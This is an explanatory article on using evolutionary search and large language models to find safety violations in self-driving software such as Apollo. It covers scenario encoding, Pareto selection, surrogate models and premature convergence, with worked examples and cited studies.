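# Finding safety violations in deep learning systems with evolutionary search and large language models

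## What is search-based testing, and why use it on systems built from several learned components?

Search-based testing is a method for finding failures in software. An algorithm runs a batch of tests, scores each one by how close it came to making the software fail, and builds the next batch from the tests that scored highest. Over the past ten years, researchers have used it to test self-driving software in simulation, and since 2024 some have had large language models write part of the tests.

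In *An LLM-enhanced Multi-objective Evolutionary Search for Autonomous Driving Test Scenario Generation*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used such a search, in a tool called LEADE, to find a collision involving a simulated car. The car was driven by Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It is about to turn left at an intersection in San Francisco as two vehicles approach from the opposite side, one behind the other. The car stops to let the first one pass, then accelerates into the turn and hits the second. The researchers attributed the crash to a wrong calculation of the second vehicle's distance and speed.

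A test like this is a *scenario*. It specifies a road, a start and a destination for the tested car, the weather, and the movements of other road users, usually as a list of points with a speed at each. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional scenarios, which describe a situation in words (a car turns left across two oncoming vehicles), from concrete ones, which fix every value so that anyone can rerun them. One functional scenario covers countless concrete ones, and Apollo presumably handles most of them without trouble, so the search has to find the ones where it fails.

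The car being tested is called the *ego vehicle*. A *simulator* generates the signals that the car's cameras and laser scanner (lidar) would record on the street, feeds them to the driving software, and moves the car as the software commands. Because the simulator placed every object, it has an exact record of the scene, which testers can compare with what the software detected. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) relies on this comparison throughout.

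Testing also requires a definition of failure. The LEADE experiments set two *safety requirements* for Apollo: avoid collisions with other road users, and reach the destination. A run that breaks either requirement is a *safety violation*. The rule that decides whether a run broke a requirement is the *oracle*. Here it uses two distances, how close the ego vehicle came to any other road user during the run and how far it was from its destination at the end.

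### What happens inside Apollo

The driving system Apollo has separate modules that pass results to one another, whereas an end-to-end driving system uses a single large network to turn sensor data into steering and braking commands. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) call software like Apollo a *multi-component deep learning system* in *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*. Such a system contains several learned models, and its parts are tightly coupled, which together make the behaviour of the whole hard to predict. Healthcare and financial software may also fit the description, but their experiments are all on Apollo. Most other experiments in this field also use Apollo, which has become the default test subject according to *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024).

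Apollo's documentation for version 3.0 describes what each component does, and *Moving Forward* (2024) describes the same broad layout in version 9.0. Perception turns raw camera, radar and lidar data into a list of obstacles, each with a position, size, heading and speed, and it reads the traffic lights. In version 7.0, one neural network processes the camera images, another processes the lidar data, and a fixed procedure merges their two lists. Localisation estimates the car's position from satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors. Perception uses that position and a detailed map to determine when and where to look for a traffic light.

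The prediction component takes the obstacles and the car's location and forecasts where each obstacle will go. If a vehicle calls for caution, a neural network forecasts its path from a map of the surroundings, and for an ordinary vehicle, a sampling method produces eight seconds of likely movement, as *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. The routing component supplies the sequence of lanes that leads to the destination.

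The planning module uses the forecasts, traffic lights, route, location and the car's own state to compute a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point. Much of this module is a hand-written hierarchy. *SafePlanner* (2026) lists 14 "scenes", such as an unprotected right turn at a traffic light, and each scene is divided into stages and each stage into tasks. The control module then converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. It uses classical feedback controllers, according to *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so the learned parts of Apollo are mainly in the modules that run before planning.

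In the left turn, a wrong speed from perception or a wrong forecast from prediction could explain the bad estimate. Either error would have been harmless if planning had waited for a wider gap, or if the second vehicle had been further back.

Pham and colleagues traced one such case. Apollo 7.0 detected a pedestrian and planned a path that allowed for them, but for about four seconds before the crash it detected the pedestrian only 45% of the time. During a gap of a few frames, the planning module produced a new path as if nobody were there. Reliable detection returned half a second before impact, and the car braked too late. Losing a pedestrian for a few frames is a small error, but it led to a collision because Apollo replanned during the gap and the car was then too close to stop. A perception failure alone can also cause a crash. In another run, Apollo failed to detect a deer for the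 entire crossing and drove into it. But after examining the cases by hand, Pham and colleagues concluded that the cause was "often a chain of failures".

### Why not test each module alone?

Many of the things the perception module misses in labelled images never matter on the road. This limits what we can learn from counting its misses on a few thousand images, even though that would take much less effort than search-based testing.

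Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured this in Pylot, another open-source modular driving system. They took 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times. Shifting or resizing the boxes that perception draws around objects by up to 20% caused a failure in 6% of runs. Moving the forecast paths of other vehicles by up to half a metre caused failures in 17%, and moving Pylot's own planned path by up to 20 centimetres did so in 15%. The rest of the system compensated for most of these smaller errors. Failures became common only under heavy noise, reaching 45% when the forecasts were off by as much as a metre. A trained network's mistakes are probably harder to compensate for than random noise, because they can be consistent. The detector that missed the deer missed it every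 time, so later modules had no correct detections with which to smooth out the error.

Module tests also miss failures that appear only when the car is moving. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested steering networks on stored datasets and in a simulated vehicle, where each steering command changes what the camera records next. The dataset tests missed many of the safety violations that occurred in simulation, but when they did produce large errors, severe violations always followed in the vehicle. These networks were end-to-end, so the missed violations can't have come from mismatches between modules. Apollo has the same feedback loop, and its modules also pass data to one another.

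For these reasons researchers mostly test the complete system as a black box, choosing the scenario and watching what the vehicle does while leaving the internal messages alone. They don't have to model how the modules interact, but a collision alone doesn't show which module failed. When Wang and colleagues ran two existing search tools on Pylot and checked every module's output afterwards, they could attribute only 126 of 363 collisions to a single module. In the others, several modules had typically gone wrong. Prediction accounted for 74 of the 126 and control for 5, so a search that doesn't distinguish between modules can spend most of its time on the weakest one.

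Testers can observe a system's internal activity, but this can slow testing. Pham and colleagues monitored Apollo's internal channels and recorded which neurons were active in its perception networks. The recording was so slow that they had to run the simulator at a fifth of normal speed.

### Why failures are hard to find by driving around

On real roads the arithmetic is discouraging. American drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far a driverless fleet would have to go without a single death to show that it does no worse. Let R be the probability of getting through one mile without a fatality. The probability of getting through n miles is then Rⁿ. For confidence C, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers should have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record,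 which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C at 95% and the human fatality rate, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Fleets have grown a lot in the ten years since then. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven 271 million miles without a human driver, so the distance is now achievable. But the formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout, and a developer who wants to check next week's software can't wait for another 275 million miles.

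Less serious crashes are more common, but still inconveniently rare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is about one crash every 780,000 miles, or three and a half years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Simulating ordinary traffic removes the danger, but crashes remain just as rare, so a simulator running in real time would take equally long to produce one unless the driving were spread over many machines.

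Testers can generate random scenarios with heavy traffic at an intersection. These work better than ordinary traffic, but they are still limited because failures depend on combinations of conditions. In the simulated tests of *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), failures rarely came from one extreme value, such as a very short time to collision. They came from particular combinations of distance and relative speed, in one scenario with more than 150 metres between the vehicles, so setting every parameter to its most dangerous value would miss them.

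Suppose, for example, that a crash requires five settings to each fall within a particular tenth of their range. A random scenario would meet all five conditions once in 100,000 tries on average. LEADE took about 23 seconds to generate and run a scenario, so 100,000 tries at that pace would take nearly four weeks.

### Turning the tests into a search

Those 99,999 harmless runs would all get the same verdict from the oracle: no violation. Search-based testing adds a graded score, the *fitness*, so that some harmless runs count as more promising than others. The basic score in LEADE is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another road user at any moment of the run:

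min over t of √((xₚ(t) − xₑ(t))² + (yₚ(t) − yₑ(t))²),

where e stands for the ego vehicle, p for the other road user, and t runs over positions recorded once a second. A left turn in which the second vehicle clears the ego vehicle by two metres is a better lead than one with twenty metres to spare. Finding a collision is now a matter of making a number small, and there are plenty of algorithms for that.

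Search-based testing works better when small changes to a scenario cause small changes in the score. This is often true in driving, since a vehicle that sets off slightly earlier usually arrives slightly earlier. But the ego vehicle reacts to what it detects, and a tiny change can make it go instead of wait, so the score is sometimes a poor guide to which scenarios to try next.

Most of the tools use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a small set of scenarios, the *population* (four to eight in LEADE), and runs and scores them. High-scoring scenarios become parents. In *crossover*, two parents swap parts, so a new scenario might combine the oncoming vehicles of one with the pedestrian or weather of the other. *Mutation* randomly alters a single scenario, for example by making the second oncoming vehicle enter the intersection slightly faster. LEADE mutates whichever road user came closest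 to the ego vehicle, or the weather and time of day. The algorithm then picks the best of the parents and offspring to form the next *generation*, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. A day-long run tests about 3,700 scenarios. Besides closeness to a crash, the tools usually score how much a scenario differs from earlier tests, and a multi-objective algorithm such as NSGA-II handles the trade-off.

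The newest part of this approach is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes text in response to a request. A scenario is a short program, so an LLM can write one.

In 2016, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested driver-assistance systems using multi-objective search assisted by neural networks. AV-Fuzzer (2020) evolved the manoeuvres of surrounding traffic to test full driving systems, and MOSAT (2022) did so with several objectives at once. LEADE added an LLM in 2024. In 2025, largely the same group published μMOEA, a closely related method that they present as suitable for multi-component deep learning systems in general. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found 91 studies that use generative AI to test driving software.

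## How does a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm find a violation?

A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm optimizes scenarios for several goals at once, usually closeness to a violation and difference from earlier tests. The standard choice is NSGA-II, a general-purpose algorithm from 2002.

### Writing a scenario as genes

Crossover and mutation need a scenario made of interchangeable pieces. In μMOEA, Tian and colleagues make each road user a *chromosome* and each of its actions a *gene*. The left turn in San Francisco would have two chromosomes, one for each oncoming vehicle. Swapping one of these chromosomes into another scenario puts that vehicle and all its actions into new traffic.

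Tools differ in what they use as genes. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each vehicle two rows of genes, with one entry per second. One row holds the vehicle's speed and the other its manoeuvre (go straight, change lanes left or change lanes right). Three vehicles driving for 30 seconds therefore need 180 genes. LEADE uses waypoints instead, so a gene might place a truck 30 metres along lane 39, moving at 6 metres per second.

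Both encodings allow a vehicle to spend the whole run too far from the ego vehicle to affect it. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) avoids this by defining positions relative to the ego vehicle. It places the ego vehicle in the middle of an imaginary nine-square grid, and each gene sends another vehicle to one of the eight outer squares at a given speed, so the search doesn't first have to evolve scenarios in which the vehicles are close enough to collide.

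The choice of genes also limits which failures the search can find. AV-Fuzzer only changes how nearby vehicles drive and only counts collisions between vehicles. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which presents a tool that covers a wider range of scenarios and failures, reports that AV-Fuzzer's design would make it miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found. At least one of the 26 involved no other vehicle, so AV-Fuzzer could not have found it however long it searched.

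Recombining genes can also produce impossible traffic. LEADE checks every mutated path and regenerates it if a vehicle goes backwards along its lane or breaks the speed limit, or if a pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second. PAFOT checks each move during the run, and if the next square isn't adjacent to the current one, it substitutes a square that is.

### Scoring closeness and difference

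After each run, the tool calculates how close the system came to a violation. This score is the *criticality* of scenario s:

f_c(s) = min over t of SV(t),

where SV(t) is the distance to a violation at time t. For collisions, SV(t) can simply be the distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest other road user, as in LEADE. Lower is better for the tester. The formula takes the minimum because one dangerous moment is enough. An average over the run would favour a car that sits ten metres behind a bus for a minute over one that nearly hits a pedestrian and then drives off down an empty street.

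Distance alone is a crude measure of danger, since ten metres is plenty at walking pace and very little on a motorway. AV-Fuzzer takes speed into account. In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) define the *safety potential* as

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far a vehicle can travel before it hits something and d_stop is how far it needs to stop with comfortable braking. Suppose that comfortable braking means slowing by 4 metres per second every second. A car doing 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, so with a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead its δ is −10. A car doing 5 metres per second needs about 3 metres, so with the lorry only 10 metres ahead its δ is about 7. Plain distance would rank the second case as more dangerous, which is clearly wrong. AV-Fuzzer calculates δ both along and across the direction of travel, and its fitness is the lowest value during the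 run.

The other goal, *diversity*, compares the paths of the road users in one scenario with those in earlier ones. μMOEA builds the score in three steps. For two road users n and m, it adds up the distances between their matching waypoints:

TD(n, m) = Σₖ √((xₙₖ − xₘₖ)² + (yₙₖ − yₘₖ)²).

For two scenarios i and j, it averages TD over every pair made of one road user from i and one from j, which gives ED(i, j). The diversity of scenario i is then the average of ED(i, j) over the set P of earlier tests:

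f_d(i) = (1/|P|) Σⱼ ED(i, j).

A higher TD is better. TD is measured in metres, but its values can be large because it is a sum. For example, a vehicle that follows an earlier vehicle's path five metres to one side over ten waypoints counts as 50 metres different.

Because the formula averages over every pair, it can give a scenario a large difference score against an exact copy of itself. Suppose a scenario has two vehicles whose paths are 200 metres apart by this measure. When the scenario is compared with its copy, two of the four pairs match and score 0, while the other two score 200, so the average is 100 metres. That is twice the score of the five-metre shift. The formula therefore partly rewards scenarios for having road users that are spread out, whether or not the scenario is new. Matching each vehicle with its closest counterpart before averaging would fix this.

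LEADE uses the same average, but its set P contains only the scenarios that have already produced a violation. It therefore penalises a repeat of a known violation but not a repeat of a harmless run. Tian and colleagues also gave LEADE a third goal, road coverage, which counts the waypoints that no earlier scenario used.

Getting close to a violation often conflicts with keeping scenarios different from one another. Once the search has found a crash, the easiest way to get close to another is to change the first one slightly, which gives a low diversity score. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for which scenarios to keep when one is closer to a violation and another is more different.

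### Choosing which scenarios survive

NSGA-II's rule starts from *Pareto dominance*. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. For example, a scenario dominates another if it is both closer to a collision and more diverse, but not if it is closer and less diverse.

Suppose the population size is three. The algorithm has run three parents and three offspring, and must now choose which three of the six to keep.

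| Scenario | Closest distance (m) | Diversity (m) | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 1.0 | 30 | 1 | 0.72 |
| F | 1.2 | 32 | 1 | 1.40 |
| D | 3.0 | 60 | 1 | infinite |
| C | 2.0 | 25 | 2 | not needed |
| E | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | not needed |

A dominates E because it came closer to a collision and was more diverse. B dominates C for the same reason. Nothing dominates A, B, D or F, because in any pair of them, each is better on one score and worse on the other. These four make up the first *Pareto front*. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the comparison on the rest. Neither C nor E dominates the other, so they form the second front. This procedure is called *non-dominated sorting*.

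The algorithm fills the next generation from the first front before it considers the second. Here the first front has four members for three places, so it needs a tie-break. NSGA-II uses *crowding distance*, which measures how isolated a scenario's scores are from those of its neighbours on the front. The scenarios at either end, A and D, get an infinite value, so they always stay. For one in the middle, the algorithm takes the gap between its two neighbours on each goal, divides it by the full range of the front on that goal, and adds up the results:

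B: (1.2 − 0.5)/2.5 + (32 − 10)/50 = 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72

F: (3.0 − 1.0)/2.5 + (60 − 30)/50 = 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40

F is more isolated, so the next generation consists of A, D and F. B drops out even though it came closer to a collision than F did.

D survives although it stayed three metres from any collision, and it would have survived at 30 metres too, because nothing else in the group was as diverse. Keeping D may be useful if it is the start of a completely different kind of crash. But D could also be a scenario in which one vehicle passes the ego vehicle harmlessly in the next lane and then drives off through distant streets, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. LEADE's population is small, so giving one place to the most diverse scenario uses up a noticeable share of it.

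Crowding distance compares only scores, not what happened on the road, which is one reason the search can still return near-copies of the same crash.

A is guaranteed to keep its place only until another scenario comes at least as close to a collision. Meanwhile, the search uses A's genes to create new scenarios. If one of A's descendants closes the remaining half metre and collides, the oracle reports a violation and the tool stores that scenario. The search then continues because testers want to find more than one failure.

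### Changing the survivors

A plain genetic algorithm randomly selects which surviving scenarios to change. For each scenario, the tool draws a random number and compares it with a fixed threshold to decide whether to apply crossover or mutation.

In AV-Fuzzer, the surrounding vehicles can follow their lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down towards a target speed between 0 and 41 metres per second. Li and colleagues call the whole scenario a chromosome and each manoeuvre a gene, so their chromosome is larger than μMOEA's, but the operations are similar. Crossover picks one vehicle from each of two scenarios and swaps them, with a probability of 0.4. Mutation replaces one manoeuvre with another, with a probability of 0.3. Li and colleagues tried probabilities in the range that earlier work recommends and kept the pair that led to violations fastest.

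AV-Fuzzer uses only the safety potential as its score, so it doesn't need Pareto fronts. It selects by *roulette*, which gives each scenario a chance of survival in proportion to its fitness. For this selection, more dangerous scenarios get higher scores. A scenario with a score of 120 is about a quarter more likely to be picked than one with 95. Li and colleagues wanted weak scenarios to survive sometimes, because a weak scenario may contain one vehicle that becomes dangerous in different traffic.

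AV-Fuzzer adds two steps to a basic genetic algorithm. When it finds a promising scenario, it pauses the main search and fills a separate population with copies of that scenario. It then mutates the copies at twice the usual rate, on the theory that a scenario similar to a near miss probably ends in a crash. If fitness stops improving on the average of the last five generations, AV-Fuzzer creates 1,000 random candidates and restarts the search with those whose paths differ most from everything it has tried.

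The search can be slow if it changes one manoeuvre at a time. In Chen and colleagues' encoding, a mutation that raises a vehicle's speed from 10 to 15 metres per second for one second moves it about five metres further along its path. If the vehicle reaches the junction several seconds after the ego vehicle has left, the search needs many of these changes, and most of the intermediate steps may score no better than the starting point. Chen and colleagues added a mutation that changes the speed by 1 metre per second for the entire approach, which shifts the vehicle by 20 metres if the approach lasts 20 seconds.

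*MOSAT* (2022) makes larger changes by inserting several manoeuvres together. It builds scenarios from *atomic manoeuvres*, which are single driving actions, and *motif patterns*, which are sequences of these actions that are likely to challenge the driving system. For example, a motif could make a vehicle overtake, cut in and then brake, adding all three manoeuvres at once. If there were five possible manoeuvres, random mutation that rewrote exactly the right three genes would still choose the right three manoeuvres only once in 125 tries on average, and any two of the three might pose no danger by themselves.

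The patterns come from real crashes, according to *MARL-OT* (2025). This makes the scenarios more plausible, but it presumably also steers the search towards situations that human drivers have already got into. A driving system may fail in ways that people don't. MOSAT also keeps the atomic manoeuvres, so it can still produce other sequences. It selects scenarios with a multi-objective algorithm that rewards both danger and diversity, an approach that the later LLM-based tools adopted.

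### Is Pareto selection better than a single score?

A simpler alternative is to combine the goals into one number and keep the scenarios with the highest totals. But someone then has to decide how much weight to give closeness relative to diversity.

In the worked example, let each scenario's score be its diversity minus w times its distance. With w = 5, the top three are D, F and B, so the search discards A, the nearest miss. With w = 30, they are B, F and A, and it discards D. With w = 100, they are A, B and E, so it keeps E, which is worse than A on both diversity and distance, and discards F, which no scenario dominates. The right weight is hard to know before the search has shown what scores are achievable.

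Another problem with a weighted sum is that no weight puts F first. F beats B only if w is below 10 and beats D only if w is above about 15.6, so a search that followed only the top scorer would never pick it. This is because F's scores lie in a slight dent in the front, and a candidate in a dent never has the best weighted sum.

Adding scores together also hides how a scenario earned its total. *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 points for a collision and up to 4 points for each of three measures of closeness and speed. A scenario with no collision can therefore score 12, the same as a collision that earns only 2 points on those measures. In practice most collisions probably score higher, since vehicles that collide have also come very close. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which describes an earlier test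 of Apollo, avoids the overlap by giving each accident a weight of 1,000. It also argues that its goals don't conflict and so can safely go into one formula.

That argument is reasonable when all the goals are signs of danger, and a single score can then work very well. PAFOT's score adds up four measures, including time to collision and distance. In ten repeated experiments, 3,981 of its 4,945 scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 997 of 4,000 random ones. But the driving system was the simple one built into the CARLA simulator. PAFOT's score also doesn't reward diversity, so we can't tell from the collision count how many different problems it found. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues planned to add diversity as a goal and switch to an algorithm such as NSGA-II.

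Direct comparisons of single-objective and multi-objective search are less common than one might expect. *A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* presents a tool called AmbieGen and compares both kinds of search with random search on three autonomous systems. Both beat random search. The multi-objective search found tests of the same quality as the single-objective search, and more unique ones in the same time. Theory predicts this result, since only the multi-objective search rewarded variety.

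A more recent comparison is less favorable to Pareto selection. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify images, detect paraphrases and write code. They damaged the inputs in four ways, such as blur and noise for images, at six levels each, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. The two goals were to reduce the model's performance as much as possible and to keep the damaged inputs similar to the originals. They ran all 1,296 combinations for each dataset, which nobody can do for driving scenarios, so they knew the true Pareto front.

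They then measured how quickly four methods found that front. TESTNAV is NSGA-II applied to this problem. The scalar genetic algorithm used the same crossover, mutation and population size, but ranked each combination by the lower of its two scores. Greedy search repeatedly moved to the best neighbouring combination and restarted when it could go no further. Random search tried the combinations in random order. The figures below are the share of the true front each method had found, averaged over the whole run, so random search gets about 0.5. Each dataset appears twice, once for each of the two similarity measures Arif and colleagues used.

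| Dataset and similarity measure | Size of true front | TESTNAV | Scalar genetic | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | 27 | 0.704 | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | 27 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.503 |
| Paraphrases, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrases, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.782 | 0.514 |
| Code (HumanEval), chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.502 |
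| Code (HumanEval), BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.522 |
| Code (MBPP), chrF | 24 | 0.697 | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.514 |
| Code (MBPP), BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | 0.631 | 0.751 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV beat random search in all eight settings but came first in only three, with a clear lead on images and a narrow one on one of the code datasets. Greedy search won three of the others and the scalar genetic algorithm won two. This was despite Arif and colleagues tuning NSGA-II's settings on these same datasets, which should have helped TESTNAV.

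Their explanation is that Pareto selection helps when the front is broad, because a search guided by a single score reaches only one part of it. The front sizes mostly fit this explanation. TESTNAV lost in all four settings where the front had 20 members or fewer. But it also lost to greedy search on the largest front, which had 30 members, so size alone can't explain the results.

Arif and colleagues also ran the evolutionary search with one goal at a time. When the only goal was a drop in performance, the search scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random search, because it kept choosing heavily damaged inputs. In driving, this would be like causing a crash by having a lorry drive straight into the car. When the only goal was similarity, the search scored between 0.612 and 0.771, and the top of that range is above TESTNAV's best score. They conclude that both goals are necessary,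 but the evidence is much stronger for including similarity than for including the drop in performance.

It is unclear how much of this applies to driving. TESTNAV used a population of 110 in a space of 1,296 combinations, and in the runs where it found the complete front, it had to try between 36% and 89% of them. A driving tool tries a handful of scenarios at a time and explores a tiny fraction of a far larger space. Recovering the whole front is also not quite what a driving tester wants, because some scenarios on it, like D, aren't failures. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that NSGA-II is the best choice just because most tools use it.

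Pareto selection also becomes weaker as the number of goals grows. If scores are independent, one random scenario dominates another with a probability of 1/4 for two goals, 1/8 for three, and 1/1,024 for ten. With ten goals, almost every scenario lands on the first front, so sorting barely distinguishes between them. This is a problem for testers who want a separate goal for each safety requirement. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2020) describes several extensions of NSGA-II for such cases. NSGA-III spreads the search across a set of reference points. MOSA tries to achieve each goal individually instead of looking for trade-offs. This suits testing better, because a tester with ten requirements would be satisfied with ten scenarios that each violate a different one.

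### The cost of simulation, and how to avoid some of it

Breeding and sorting scenarios takes almost no time compared with running them. In 2020, AV-Fuzzer needed an average of 3.6 minutes per simulation, so a ten-hour search could run about 170. Measuring fitness also slowed the simulation, because the simulator had to pause for each measurement, so Li and colleagues limited measurements to four per second of driving. Later set-ups are faster. Shimanuki and colleagues ran 36,000 simulations of two vehicles at an intersection in about 135 hours, or 13.5 seconds each.

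PAFOT saves time without any extra components by stopping a run as soon as there is a collision, so runs get shorter on average as the search finds more collisions. Its scenarios took 28 seconds on average, while random ones took 54 because most of them ran to the 60-second limit. Measuring diversity also takes little compute. If the test fixes the other road users' paths in advance, the tool can compare those paths before running anything, which is how AV-Fuzzer sorts through 1,000 candidates at each restart. Criticality takes much longer to measure because it depends on what the ego vehicle does, so the tool has to run the simulation.

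A *surrogate model* is a fast learned predictor of that score. The tool first runs some scenarios in the simulator and trains the model to predict each scenario's score from its genes. It then creates many more offspring than it has time to simulate, runs only those that the model rates as promising, and adds the new results to the training data. A tool that can run 3,700 scenarios in a day could consider 37,000 if it simulated one in ten. The neural networks that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used in 2016 were an early version of this idea. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, describe the purpose as focusing the testing budget on the most critical parts of the input space.

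*On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes SAMOTA, a 2022 tool that uses surrogate models at two scales. SAMOTA trains global models on all the tests so far and uses them to pick the best candidate for each requirement that the search hasn't yet violated. It then groups the promising tests into clusters and trains a local model on each cluster. A local model only has to be accurate in a small region, which is much easier than predicting how the car will behave everywhere.

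*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of cause and effect for the same purpose. Its tool, CART, learns from past tests how the inputs affect the outcome, uses the model to choose promising tests, and runs only those. On the driving system Pylot, CART exposed more violations than several recent search algorithms, and more efficiently.

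Surrogates work less well for long or complicated scenarios. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) uses tests of up to 2,500 consecutive actions, and it leaves SAMOTA out of its comparison on the grounds that an accurate surrogate is unrealistic for such long inputs. Sudden changes in the score are probably a problem too. If the ego vehicle waits when an oncoming car is 30 metres away but goes when it is 31 metres away, the closest distance between them may jump from ten metres to zero. A surrogate trained on a few hundred runs will tend to smooth over the jump, which may be where many of the crashes are.

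The surrogate's errors matter more when it underestimates danger. If it wrongly rates a harmless scenario as dangerous, the tool wastes one simulation but gets a useful correction for the surrogate's training data. If it wrongly rates a dangerous scenario as harmless, the tool never simulates it, so it misses the violation and can't correct the surrogate. Simulating a few randomly chosen rejected scenarios can reduce this risk, but it uses some of the simulations the tool was trying to save.

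## Why does the search return near-copies of one failure?

Evolutionary search tends to find one kind of failure and then keep finding it. Chen and colleagues plotted 100 consecutive steps of AV-Fuzzer testing Apollo, and most of the collisions were of the same type. Apollo could also fail in other ways. On straight roads AV-Fuzzer found six types of collision, while Chen and colleagues' own tool found up to 12 in a single run.

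The general name for this is *premature convergence*. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) defines it as a population collapsing to copies of one solution, or a set of very similar ones, before the search has properly explored the space.

### How one scenario takes over

Suppose a population has four scenarios. In one, an oncoming vehicle passes within half a metre of the ego vehicle during a left turn. In the other three, nothing comes within ten metres. A small mutation of the near miss usually gives another near miss, perhaps at 0.4 or 0.6 metres, which scores better than the other three scenarios and replaces one of them. If every version of the near miss stays in the population and adds one surviving child per generation, there are two versions after one generation and four after two, which fills the population. One of the discarded scenarios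 may have needed only a few more changes to become a different crash.

Crossover then stops being useful. If the algorithm swaps vehicles between two versions of the same left turn, it gets a third version of that turn, which mutation could have produced. Sudholt notes that in the worst case the algorithm behaves like a local search, with the extra work of maintaining many similar solutions.

This can happen even when the algorithm doesn't favour good parents. Sudholt's survey covers proofs about a deliberately simple problem called TwoMax. A solution is a string of n zeros and ones, and its score is

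f(x) = max(number of ones in x, number of zeros in x).

The two best solutions, all zeros and all ones, are as far apart as two strings can be. The algorithm picks a parent at random regardless of its score and flips each bit with probability 1/n to make a child. It then replaces the worst member of the population with the child if the child scores at least as well.

Suppose n is 30 and the population has just reached the all-zeros string. Whenever the algorithm picks that string as a parent, it has a 36% chance of flipping no bits and producing an exact copy. The chance of flipping all 30 bits, which would produce all ones, is about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁴. Unless the population is large relative to n, copies of the first solution almost always take over before the algorithm finds the second.

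If exact copies are banned, near-copies fill the population instead. The all-zeros string, for example, has 30 neighbours that contain a single 1, each with a score of 29. A driving scenario has even more near-copies, since the search can shift a vehicle by a centimetre.

Requiring every member to have a different score fails too. Strings with zero, one, two and three ones score 30, 29, 28 and 27, so a population can have a good spread of scores while all its members are on one side of the problem. NSGA-II's crowding distance also spreads out scores and has a similar weakness, although the TwoMax proofs don't apply to it directly because it uses at least two scores for each member.

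### When do the copies matter?

Near-copies of one failure don't always matter. One collision is enough to show that Apollo breaks a safety requirement, and a developer fixing the left turn may even want dozens of variants to see at what speed and distance the crash stops happening.

Copies are a problem for a tester who wants a list of separate faults, because each copy uses up a simulation and someone has to sort through the results. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in a slight rotation of a piece of luggage. In one configuration of *DreamTest* (2026), which tests trained control agents, 33.0 of 36.8 failures were exact replays. Removing exact duplicates can still leave many similar failures. *Dynasto* (2026), a driving study, had roughly 200 failures left after this step, and clustering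 grouped them into about 12 patterns.

Near-copies also make it harder to work out what causes a failure. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) point to earlier work that learns rules from failing tests. A rule might link missed pedestrians to sharp bends, which would suggest a camera with a wider field of view. But if every failing test has the same bend, speed and weather, the tests can't show which of the three matters.

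### Different scores, similar tests

Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto optimisation is unsuited to covering the whole range of inputs that cause failures. Their main example is an industrial valet parking system, tested with a hidden pedestrian who walks into the path of a car as it parks itself. Each test has three inputs: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how long the pedestrian waits before setting off. The search favours tests in which the car comes closer to the pedestrian and is moving faster at that moment.

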